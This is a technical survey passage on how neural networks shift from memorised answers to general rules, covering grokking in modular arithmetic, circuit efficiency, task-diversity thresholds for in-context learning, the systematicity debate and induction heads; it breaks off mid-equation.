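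The best-understood case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With modulus 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and sums of 113 or more start again from 0, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about its size or its neighbours. It soon answered every training pair correctly, but its test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when it rose to nearly 100%.

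Both numbers in a test pair appear in training, but never as that pair, so the test is in-distribution. The experiment shows how a network replaces memorised answers with a rule within one context.

### Addition by rotation

The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding angles. For a whole number k, the frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The first weights turn the input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point at angle wa, and do the same for b. The attention and MLP steps then combine the two points:

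cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The output weights use these values to score every possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b and c differ by a multiple of 113, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. The network therefore needs no separate step to start again from 0 when the sum reaches 113.

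On a clock with seven hours, for example, 5 + 4 = 2. With k = 1, each hour takes up 51.4°. So 5 lies at 257.1°, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97), and 4 lies at 205.7°, with coordinates (−0.90, −0.43). The first formula gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. These are the coordinates of 2, which lies at 102.9°. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, 0 and 4 score −0.22, and 5 and 6 score −0.90.

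On a circle with 113 positions, the closest wrong answer is only 3.2° from the correct one and scores 0.998 against the correct answer's 1, so one circle hardly separates them. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied added up the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer that is close to the correct one on one circle is farther away on others. If all five circles counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

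Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies in the weights and tested whether the network depended on them. Removing any one of the five from the outputs raised the loss considerably, whereas removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%. The MLP represented the five sines and five cosines in ten directions of its activity. When the team kept only those ten directions, the loss halved. When they removed only those ten, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

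Other networks do modular addition differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that one-layer perceptrons use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, far more than transformers do, and that changing the training settings can produce different circuits.

The rotation algorithm can also perform multiplication. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a transformer multiplies modulo a prime by turning multiplication into addition. Every number except 0 is a power of one suitable base, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, so their product is 3⁹. Powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ equals 3³, which is 6, the correct answer. Earlier analyses used coordinates suited to addition, so they found a dense mixture of frequencies and no clear algorithm.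 Researchers can therefore mistake a general circuit for memorised answers if they analyse it in the wrong coordinates.

### The circuit forms before accuracy jumps

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could track memorisation and the learned rule separately through training. They computed a restricted loss by keeping only a constant and the rotation terms at those frequencies in the network's outputs. This loss falls as the rotation circuit improves. They also computed an excluded loss on the training pairs by removing the five frequencies from the outputs. This loss stays low only while the network can answer from memory.

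| Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | begins to fall | stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The network thus built the rotation circuit over thousands of epochs while its test loss hardly changed. The memorised solution was still contributing to the scores, adding noise on new pairs. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), this noise heavily hampers the general algorithm until the network removes the memorised solution. This late clean-up is the sudden part of grokking, and the network's developers could easily mistake it for the moment the network learned the general algorithm.

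The sum of the squared weights fell while the circuit formed, then fell sharply during the clean-up. This suggests that weight decay, a penalty on large weights that Nanda and colleagues used in training, helped drive the clean-up. Their networks did not grok without it or some other form of regularisation. When they supplied enough training pairs, training and test loss fell together, without the delay. The two measures can be used to explain the jump only in hindsight, because calculating them requires the frequencies of the finished network.

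### Why weight decay favours the rule

Let P be the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With weight decay, training minimises

L = L_answers + (α/2)P²,

where L_answers is the ordinary loss and α sets the strength of the penalty. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, used this trade-off to explain why a network would give up answers that are already correct.

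They assume that two families of circuits can fit the training examples, one that memorises and one that follows the rule. Once a circuit gets every training example right, multiplying all its logits by a number above 1 makes it more confident and lowers L_answers further. But larger logits require larger weights, which increase the penalty. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from a small parameter norm. A network that contains both circuits can reduce the penalty, while keeping the logits on the training examples the same, by shifting strength from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one. If the general circuit is more efficient but takes longer to learn, the network first memorises and later groks.

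A small model shows how far the shift goes. Let each circuit produce the same logits on the training examples at strength 1, and let P_G and P_M be the norms that the general and the memorising circuit need for this. In a simple network with κ layers, multiplying all weights by s multiplies the output by s^κ, so a circuit of strength w has the norm w^(1/κ)P. The total penalty is then proportional to

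w_G^(2/κ) P_G² + w_M^(2/κ) P_M².

L_answers depends only on the sum w_G + w_M. Minimising the penalty for a fixed sum gives, if κ is below 2,

w_G / w_M = (P_M / P_G)^(2κ/(2 − κ)).

If κ is 2 or more, the optimum uses only the more efficient circuit. Varma and colleagues ran a simulation with P_G = 1, P_M = 2 and κ = 1.2. With this κ the exponent is 3, so at the optimum the general circuit is eight times as strong as the memorising one. The simulation reproduced the delayed fall in test loss. The test loss never fell when the team made the general circuit less efficient than the memorising one, and it fell immediately when both circuits learned equally fast.

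### The critical dataset size

A memorising circuit has to store one more answer for almost every new training example, so P_M grows with the number of examples, D. A circuit that follows the rule already gets the new example right, so P_G stays the same. Memorising should therefore be more efficient than following the rule when there are very few examples, and less efficient when there are many. The two are equally efficient at the critical dataset size, D_crit, where P_M(D_crit) = P_G.

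Varma and colleagues do not give a formula for P_M. Suppose, for illustration, that each memorised answer needs its own weights, with norm m. The squares add up, so P_M = m√D, and therefore

D_crit = (P_G / m)².

Putting this into the formula for the two strengths gives

w_G / w_M = (D / D_crit)^(κ/(2 − κ)).

With κ = 1.2, the general circuit is eight times as strong as the memorising one at four times the critical number of examples, and one-eighth as strong at a quarter of that number. The constant α appears in neither formula because it multiplies both circuits' penalties equally. Stronger weight decay may speed up the shift from one circuit to the other, but it should not change the critical number of examples.

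### Four predictions and their tests

The account predicts that memorising becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, but applying the rule does not. Varma and colleagues measured memorising alone by training networks on random answers to modular addition problems, which no rule can fit. They measured the rule alone by training networks on large parts of the correct table and selecting those whose logits came almost entirely from rotation. The memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce a given logit when they had more examples, and the general networks did not. The norms varied widely between random seeds, and the best memorising circuits were more efficient than some general ones.

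Varma and colleagues predicted that a network can lose a rule it has already learned, an effect they call ungrokking. If training continues on fewer examples than D_crit, memorising becomes the more efficient solution again, even though every remaining example agrees with the rule. They trained networks on the whole addition table and then on subsets of it. With small subsets, test accuracy fell from 100% to almost zero while training accuracy stayed perfect, and the change from high to low accuracy came within a narrow range of subset sizes. They also predicted that the strength of weight decay would not affect the final accuracy, and the curves for different strengths overlapped almost perfectly. Ungrokking also occurred in many of nine further tasks with modular arithmetic or permutations.

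A network trained on close to D_crit examples might keep both circuits, and its accuracy might rise late and only to a middling level. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking. The theory allows it but doesn't require it, since training could also leave only one circuit. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six clearly semi-grokked, one of them reaching 83% accuracy. Others stayed at a middling level for millions of epochs before they generalised fully.

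Ungrokking is the most persuasive of these results. If grokking were late only because a good representation is hard to find, a network that had found one should keep it. The evidence for a single critical dataset size is weaker. Networks that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with some 2,000 examples, while networks that had already learned the rule kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues themselves call the concept "oversimplified". Other researchers have also observed grokking without weight decay, so something besides weight decay must favour the rule. The account also doesn't explain why the general circuit is slower to learn.

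Efficiency, like the learning coefficient λ, is measured only on the training examples, so weight decay would favour an English-only refusal rule over a general one if the English-only rule required a smaller weight norm.

### Model size and the speed of memorising

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, asked when networks memorise answers before learning the rule. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the division table modulo a prime. Networks with capacities well above the size of their dataset still learned the rule without any delay, so the delay known as grokking does not begin as soon as a network can memorise its training data. From tests with random answers, Song and Ye estimated that their networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. Half of the table for the prime 113 amounts to about 43,000 bits if one treats the answers as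 random, so about 55,000 parameters should be enough to memorise it.

A better predictor was a race between two learning times. Song and Ye measured how many epochs a network of a given size took to memorise an equally large set of random answers, and how many it took to reach 99% accuracy on new division problems. The time for memorising depended mainly on f, the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill:

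T_mem ≈ 12.07 e^(11.11 f).

A network that had to fill half its capacity to memorise the training answers needed about 3,100 epochs to do so, while one five times as large needed about 37. Larger networks also learned the rule faster, but size sped up rule learning less than it sped up memorisation. Small networks therefore learned the rule before they could memorise the answers, while large ones memorised first and learned the rule later, a delay known as grokking.

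In all ten random seeds, the network size at which the two times crossed closely tracked the size at which grokking began. Across ten primes the rank correlation was 0.988, although grokking began at sizes about 32% smaller than predicted. Larger primes give larger tables, which take longer to memorise, and the fitted curves implied that no network would grok consistently for primes above about 168. However, Song and Ye found five cases between 173 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

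These results add to the efficiency account more than they contradict it, by addressing which circuit appears first as well as which one training ends with. The comparison of learning speeds is imprecise, because the measured time for learning the rule may include some memorising, and the size of this error varied with the task and training settings. Still, many small networks learned the rule without any delay, so grokking is only one route to a general circuit.

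### Chains of facts

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) constructed a task that, unlike modular addition, has facts that lie outside the training context. The task is to combine two facts, as when someone who knows that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 works out when Barack's wife was born. The team invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each and trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts. They also trained it on many two-step questions built from only 95% of the facts. The remaining 2,000 facts appeared in training only on their own.

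The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but up to that point it had correctly answered at most 9.2% of new two-step questions about the familiar facts. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it correctly answered nearly all of them. It never learned to answer two-step questions about the isolated facts, even after 2 million steps.

Activation patching showed why. The lower layers looked up the first fact and wrote the linking entity, Michelle, into the residual stream. The upper layers then used this entity and the second relation to look up the second fact. Each group of layers could only look up facts stored in its own weights. Training therefore produced a second copy, in the upper layers, of each fact that served as the second step of a training question. The isolated facts had no such copy, so for questions about them, the network still found the right linking entity,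 but the upper layers could not look up the second fact.

In a second task, comparison, the network learned the values of 20 attributes, such as age, for 1,000 entities, and had to say which of two entities had the higher value or whether they were equal. Some facts again occurred only in isolation. Unlike in the first task, after grokking the network also compared entities correctly when it had seen their values only in isolation. The lower layers looked up both values at the same time, each at its own position in the text, and the upper layers compared them. Both look-ups used the same store of facts, and the comparison used values that occurred in both familiar and isolated facts.

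In a harder version, Wang and colleagues left the isolated values out of training and gave only some comparisons between those entities and familiar ones. The network answered 99.3% of the test comparisons between two such entities correctly. It had worked out most of the missing values from the comparisons, although it was never trained to output them.

The number of facts each circuit must store connects these results to circuit efficiency. If there are N single facts and training includes φN two-step questions, a memorising circuit must store (1 + φ)N answers. The general circuit for composition stores at most 2N facts, with one copy of each in the lower layers and one in the upper layers. With φ = 9, the memorising circuit stores 10N answers, compared with at most 2N facts for the general circuit. A higher φ did speed up grokking, and with φ = 18 the network answered 96.7% of new questions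 before it had finished fitting the training data. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of entities but kept φ the same, the delay hardly changed. They concluded that the delay depends on the distribution of the data rather than its size. In modular addition, adding examples changes both, because there are always 113 numbers and every extra example raises the ratio of answers to numbers.

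The same count explains why the network fails on isolated facts. Copying them into the upper layers would increase the weights without improving any training answer, so an efficient network would not do it. The rule for combining facts is general, but it can use only facts that training stored in the layers where the rule needs them. When Wang and colleagues made the upper four layers use the same weights as the lower four, the network learned to combine isolated facts, though much more slowly than familiar ones.

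### Whether grokked networks are better

Grokking often takes far more computation than fitting the training data. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the result justifies the extra computation, using transformers that share weights between layers on the same kind of two-step questions. One network grokked, fitting the training data after about 100,000 steps and reliably answering questions about isolated facts after about a million. They gave a second network extra training questions that used each isolated fact as a first step and as a second step, always together with a familiar fact. By 300,000 steps, this network was answering questions that combined two isolated facts, and its middle layers contained the correct linking entity in every case it got right. Later it was as good as the grokked network at using new facts.

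He and colleagues describe the two networks' reasoning paths as identical, but their method shows only that both contain the linking entity in a readable form, not that the later layers use it in the same way. They show more clearly that training until grokking occurred made up for missing training questions, and that adding those questions made the extra training unnecessary.

They also found what they call fake grokking. When they added questions that used the isolated facts only as second steps, accuracy on the test questions rose late, as in ordinary grokking. But the middle layers of this network did not contain the correct linking entity, and the network later failed to combine new facts with old ones. A late jump in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned the intended rule.

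Even the networks with the proper circuit had only partly learned to compose facts. He and colleagues fine-tuned them on 2,000 new facts, along with older facts and questions. The networks could use a new fact in the first step almost immediately. They could not use one in the second step, even when they had found the right linking entity, until they went through a further period of grokking or trained on many more questions. Where the facts are stored cannot fully explain this difference, since both steps use the same weights. The network may learn a new fact as a response to the entity's name in the input, and not yet be able to retrieve it from the internal version of the entity that the first step produces.

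### Grammar in language models

Language models usually see a given text only once or a few times in pretraining, so they have no separate stage at which they have fitted a fixed training set. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) looked for a comparable stage by checking which phrases had occurred in the training text. They pretrained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on about 200 million tokens from the web. They then tested the models on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. They counted a pair as exposed if the short phrase containing the difference, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", had appeared word for word in the training text.

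In five of the six kinds of grammar problem that met the selection criteria, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80% accuracy on exposed pairs before they reached it on unexposed ones. The delay ranged from 100 to 900 of the 2,000 training steps. Random divisions of the pairs into groups of the same sizes rarely produced delays as long. The sixth kind showed no delay.

This resembles grokking only loosely, because a phrase that never appeared word for word can still follow a pattern that the model has seen in thousands of other phrases. The exposed phrases may also have been easier from the start because they contain more common words, and the random divisions do not rule this out. The selection excluded many of the benchmark's 67 kinds of problem, since the models learned 19 too early to measure a delay and never reached 80% on another 27. The models were also tiny by current standards.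 The results fit a gradual spread from familiar phrases to new ones, but they do not show a general circuit replacing a memorising one.

### When the general pattern comes first

In some tasks the order of learning is reversed. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, invented a language in which words from four categories of 40 words each always appear in the order M, N, P, Q. Some categories contain smaller groups, and a word from one group of P can precede only words from a matching group of Q. A learner could pick up these narrow pairings first and later notice what they have in common, or learn the broad order first and the restrictions afterwards.

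The transformers learned the broad order first. In one model, the two broad categories that the team tracked, P and Q, were distinct after 24,000 steps, their halves after 69,000 and the smallest groups after 134,000. The sequence was the same in the average over 100 further models and in models trained on six rearrangements of the language. The models also made systematic mistakes early in training. After 15,000 steps, one model ranked all 40 Q words above every other word, but mixed permitted Q words with ones that had never occurred in that position. It had learned too general a rule, which further training narrowed.

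Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the contrast with grokking. In the invented language, the broad pattern is useful by itself because knowing that a Q word comes next reduces about 170 possible words to 40, while each later distinction only halves the number that remain. Modular addition has no comparable partial rule that gets many answers roughly right, so memorising is the quickest way to reduce the loss. The transformers in the language experiment also had only one layer and represented each word with only four numbers, which left them little capacity to memorise the 304,000 or more training strings. Song and Ye's small networks also learned their rule without memorising first.

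If training stops early, a network that memorises first will not yet apply the rule to new cases, but one that learns the broad pattern first will apply that pattern to cases where it does not hold.

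## How varied the training contexts must be

In modular addition, more training examples pushed networks towards the rule. But when a network trains on several tasks, more examples of the same tasks can push it away from the general solution. A training set can be limited because it has few examples per task, few tasks, or tasks from only a narrow range, such as rules with short outputs. These limits have different effects, which researchers have separated in small transformers.

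### Few tasks or many

In-context learning is a model's ability to work out a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied it with a very simple kind of task. Each task is a list of eight hidden numbers, w. A prompt contains up to 16 inputs x, which are also lists of eight numbers, together with their targets:

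y = w · x + noise.

The transformer has to predict each target from the pairs that come before it. Before training, the team drew M task vectors at random from a bell-shaped distribution and kept them fixed. Every training prompt used one of these vectors with new inputs and new noise, so the team could vary the number of tasks and the total number of prompts independently. The test used new vectors from the same distribution.

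They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. One knows only the M training tasks. It estimates w as a weighted average of them, in which a task counts for more the better it fits the pairs in the prompt:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ w⁽ⁱ⁾, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 here. No predictor has a lower expected loss on the training tasks. The other predictor, ridge regression, knows only the general family that the tasks come from:

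ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

Here X contains the inputs as rows, y contains the targets, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is the best predictor for new tasks.

Suppose each task is defined by a single hidden number w, the training tasks are w = 1 and w = −1, and a prompt from a new task with w = 0.5 contains the pairs (1, 0.5) and (2, 1). The predictor restricted to the training tasks gives almost all the weight to w = 1, because it fits the pairs better than w = −1 does, and more examples would not change its answer. Ridge regression estimates 2.5/5.25, or about 0.48, and gets closer to 0.5 with more examples.

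With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer closely matched a predictor based only on those tasks, and it did poorly on new ones. As the number of training tasks grew, both moved towards ridge regression, but the transformer moved much faster. It beat the predictor on new tasks while doing slightly worse on the training tasks, so it had not fully minimised its training loss. Raventós and colleagues also tested a predictor that replaced each training task with a cloud of similar tasks. The transformer did better even when they chose the cloud width that worked best, so a blurred memory of the training tasks does not explain its performance either.

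The team then gave the transformer more prompts per task. This moved its predictions away from ridge regression when there were up to 16,384 tasks, but closer to it when there were 32,768 or more. The team calls the point where the effect reverses, somewhere between those two numbers, the task diversity threshold. For a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks and stayed in that range when the team trained four times as long. Below the threshold, the smaller networks typically moved closer to ridge regression early in training and away from it later.

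The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of hidden numbers per task doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. This increase is modest compared with that in the number of tasks needed to cover the whole space, which grows exponentially. Weight decay lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse. Making the smaller transformer wider or deeper raised the threshold, as expected if memory capacity matters. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) adds that the transition also occurs when the training tasks have more structure, and that its position does not depend on which tasks the test uses.

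### The circuits on either side of the threshold

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found separate circuits for the memorised and the general solution. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K fixed Markov chains, in which the probabilities of the next symbol depend only on the current one, and tested them on sequences from new chains. With ten symbols, each chain is a 10 × 10 table of probabilities.

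The general circuit is an induction head: it finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol in the prompt and predicts what followed them. This works for any chain. The memorising circuit instead identifies which training chain produced the prompt. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector λ, and attention in the second layer averages these vectors into a task vector φ. The last MLP, written ψ below, combines φ with the current symbol sₙ to recall the right probabilities:

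φ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ), prediction = ψ(sₙ, φ).

When Gibson and colleagues copied the task vector φ from a run on one chain's prompt into a run on another chain's prompt, the network predicted using the first chain's table. The task vector therefore controls which table the network uses.

Two separate thresholds divided the results:

| Training chains | Outcome |
|---|---|
| fewer than about 94 | the network memorises the chains, and no induction head forms |
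| about 94 to 7,000 | an induction head forms, but memorisation later replaces it |
| more than about 7,000 | the general solution should last indefinitely |

The threshold is 94 chains because the induction head and the memorising circuit compete during training. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer with more chains. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gains more influence over the output and so receives larger gradients, which means a small early advantage can determine the outcome. Near 94 chains, networks that differed only in their random seed either formed an induction head early or never formed one.

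Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how quickly the network learned each circuit. When they slowed the learning of the attention pattern that the induction head needs, the threshold roughly doubled. A lack of capacity cannot explain this increase, because the architecture and the data were unchanged. When they sped up memorisation by giving the last MLP the identity of the current chain, the threshold rose about tenfold.

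Capacity probably explains the upper limit, near 7,000. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the last MLP reduced the limit by a factor of ten. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation from how long networks took to start memorising, and a second method gave about 5,000. The threshold that Raventós and colleagues found looks more like this upper limit than the lower one, because it rose with the size of the smaller transformer and networks below it approached the general solution before leaving it. Between the two limits, whether a network generalises depends on when its developers stop training.

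The simplified circuit predicted new chains almost as well as possible when it trained on enough chains and its task vector had about 100 numbers or more, enough for every entry in the table. The same layout can therefore memorise its training chains or generalise to new ones, depending on how varied the training data is, so a task vector is not in itself a sign of memorisation.

### A wide enough range

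The new tasks in both experiments came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left a region of tasks out of training. They used the regression problem again, with ten hidden numbers per task, and scaled every task vector to length 1 so that each task was a point on a sphere. Training tasks came only from a cap extending up to an angle φ from one pole, and test tasks came from the whole sphere.

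Networks trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well only on tasks inside the cap. Networks trained on larger caps did about equally well on the whole sphere, even on tasks 55° beyond the edge of the training region. The critical angle was about the same for tasks with three hidden numbers and for networks with two, three or ten layers. It rose to about 135° when the targets were noisy.

A cap of 120° covers 75% of the sphere in three dimensions and about 94% in ten, so the critical quantity seems to be the angle, not the share of tasks included in training. This requirement is demanding, because a learner that could reverse signs would need only a 90° cap, which is half the sphere. Every task outside that cap is the negative of a task inside it. The transformers did generalise partially from caps of 45° or more.

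Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks on between 4 and 2,048 tasks to compare the effects of the tasks' range and number. Networks trained on few tasks spread over a wide cap failed even on new tasks within it. When many tasks came from a narrow cap, the networks could solve new tasks inside the cap but not outside it. They learned the general solution only from many tasks spread over a wide cap, and wider caps required fewer tasks.

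When a prompt contained only a few examples, the networks trained on narrow caps beat ordinary least squares on tasks inside the cap, because they had learned where the answer must lie. Training on a narrow range therefore rewards a network for relying on that range. Goddard and colleagues cite a study in which transformers failed on task vectors at right angles to those in training, so the 120° figure may not hold for other kinds of gap.

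### The dispute over systematicity

The question of how varied training must be also arises for tasks built from words and rules. In 1988 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". They claimed that a system that manipulates symbols has this property by default, while a neural network could learn one sentence without the other.

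Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to meet this challenge by varying the training tasks. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains an ordinary transformer on 100,000 episodes, each with its own small invented language. Four words stand for colours, and three others are functions. In one language, "dax" means red and "fep" means "repeat the previous colour three times", so "dax fep" means red red red. The network receives 14 study examples and a query, and must produce the colours it stands for. Words change their meanings from episode to episode, so the network cannot store them in its weights and has to infer them from the study examples.

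The final test used a language that Lake and Baroni had kept out of training, even in versions with different words and colours. One colour word appeared only by itself in the study examples, but the queries combined it with functions. The most systematic of the trained networks answered every query correctly when it gave its most probable answer. When it sampled answers according to their probabilities, it was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% for 25 human participants. This similarity comes partly from training, because Lake and Baroni had included typical human mistakes among the target answers.

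They also applied the method to SCAN, a benchmark that translates commands such as "walk twice" into actions. In one version, the training set shows "jump" only by itself, and the test combines it with other words. A transformer with ordinary training got 99.27% of the test commands wrong. After training that repeatedly swapped the meanings of words, the error rate was 0.22%. But on commands that required longer outputs than any in training, the error rate was 100%. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar contrast. A network trained on many related tasks could combine familiar parts in new ways from examples in its prompt, even where ordinary training of the weights failed.

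Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, examined the version of Lake and Baroni's network trained only on correct answers. All functions in its training produced outputs of two to eight colours. The network could learn a new function that repeated a colour three times, but not one that repeated it nine times or one that returned it just once. When a language contained a function outside this range, the network failed even to copy answers from its study examples. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained new networks without any functions that output four colours. These networks did not reliably learn such functions at test time, although they had trained on functions with shorter and longer outputs.

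The network failed on some queries inside the training range. Goodale and Mascarenhas generated 100 random queries for the test language and tried each one with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 correctly under every assignment and 25 under none. It handled queries of the form "blue surround blue after blue thrice", where blue is the colour it had seen only by itself. It often failed when the first word was a different colour, with accuracy ranging from 62% when the colour seen only by itself was green to 16% when it was yellow. If the network had learned the rules, its accuracy would not depend on which colour that was.

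Woydt, Wüst and colleagues found in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) that Lake and Baroni's training was also less varied than it seemed. Of the 200 further languages Lake and Baroni used to check their networks, 179 had the same combination of functions as some training language, differing only in words and colours. This does not affect the comparison with humans, which used a language kept more strictly separate from the training languages. But the 100,000 training episodes contained far fewer than 100,000 different sets of rules.

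Lake and Baroni conclude that a standard network can match human systematicity if its training rewards it for combining what it has learned. They add that their method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, and that meta-learning alone will not make a standard network generalise beyond them. Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude that Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge has not been met. They argue that the network does not behave systematically, and that even if it did, good test scores would not explain why minds are systematic, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for. They report one response from Lake, a private suggestion to shuffle the study examples. This raised accuracy on the "surround" queries from 46% to 64%, so the order of the examples explains part of the failure but not most of it. Lake and Baroni do not seem to have published a reply.

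The two sides hardly disagree about range. Failures inside the training range are stronger evidence against Lake and Baroni's claim than failures outside it, though nobody has given the same queries to people, who also made mistakes on the original test. The failure on length 4, which was missing from training, is the most useful result for understanding transfer. A network that had learned "repeat n times" as a general operation would handle length 4 easily, so this one had probably learned something closer to a separate pattern for each length.

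### Rules without language

Variety can also help when the training data look nothing like the eventual task. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models on moving patterns before training them on text. Each pattern is a 12 × 12 grid of cells, each with ten possible states, and a small neural network with random weights determines how each cell changes at each step. Every sequence has its own rule, so the model can predict the next step well only by inferring that rule from earlier steps.

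The team first trained the models on 164 million tokens of this material, then on ordinary text, mathematics or code. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the text that actually follows. At 1.6 to 3 billion weights, these models ended with a perplexity 4 to 6% lower than models trained from scratch, and matched the perplexity of those models up to 1.6 times faster. Starting instead with 1.6 billion tokens of educational web text, almost ten times as much data, helped less. The gains on reasoning tests were mostly modest. On school mathematics problems, for instance, the share solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

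To find out which parts of the models produced the benefit, Lee and colleagues reset some of the weights before training on text. Resetting the attention layers did the most harm. Keeping the MLP layers made later training on web text slightly worse and made no difference for code. The models also had 22 times as many attention heads with the matching behaviour of induction heads as randomly initialised models did. The benefit therefore seems to have come mainly from the ability to find and continue a pattern in the context, while the MLPs had stored details of the automata that were useless for language.

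This suggests that variety in the underlying rules can transfer further than variety in words or topics. Web text covers a huge range of topics, but a model can reduce much of its early loss by learning which words tend to occur together, a shortcut that the automata lack. But the evidence is indirect, because Lee and colleagues did not vary the number of rules while keeping everything else the same. More varied rules were also not always better. Code benefited most from fairly simple patterns and web text from more complex ones. The gains from automata with only two states per cell kept growing with more data, while the gains from those with ten or fifteen levelled off.

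### More contexts or more examples

A developer with a fixed number of training examples has to choose between covering new contexts and adding examples of the old ones. In the regression experiments, when about 128 million prompts were split across 64 tasks, each task received two million, and the transformer learned little more than those tasks. When the same total was split across 32,768 tasks, each received only about 3,900 prompts, and the transformer solved new tasks almost as well as possible. Extra examples help most once there are enough contexts, because adding prompts made the transformer more general with 32,768 tasks but would have made it more specialised with 64.

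Varied training contexts mainly help a network generalise to the kinds of variation they include. Swapping the meanings of words in existing commands taught the SCAN network to handle a new word, but did not help it produce longer outputs. By the same reasoning, a developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests in every language should expect more from training on requests in ten languages than from training on ten times as many requests in English. Training in ten languages might still do little to make the model refuse requests hidden in computer code.

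The thresholds do not carry over to such a case. They come from small networks that started from random weights, and it is unclear how to count the tasks in a large collection of text. The Llama models needed refusal examples in only one language, probably because pretraining had already taught them to process the other languages similarly. The number of contexts needed for fine-tuning therefore depends on which differences between contexts the model can already ignore.

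## Circuits that operate on variables instead of particular words

Language models can often follow a pattern regardless of which words fill it. A reader who has seen "mof zib" in a text will expect "zib" after the next "mof", without knowing either word. Transformers do this too, and researchers have traced the circuits responsible. These circuits perform the same operation on whatever tokens the prompt contains, so they are the most direct evidence that networks build higher-level circuits.

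### Copying with two attention heads

The simplest example is the induction head, the general circuit from the Markov chain experiment. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain how it works together with another head in an earlier layer. Suppose the prompt is "mof zib tak mof":

1. A previous-token head attends from each position to the position before it, and copies the token there into the residual stream. The stream at "zib" now also records that "mof" came before it.
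2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the last "mof", with these records. Only the record at "zib" matches, so the head attends to "zib" and makes it more likely as the next token.

The matrices involved explain why this works for any token. Let xₜ be the vector of the token at position t. The previous-token head adds W_OV xₜ₋₁ to the stream at position t, where W_OV is its output matrix. From the current position T, the induction head gives position t the score

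score(t) = x_T · (W_QK W_OV xₜ₋₁),

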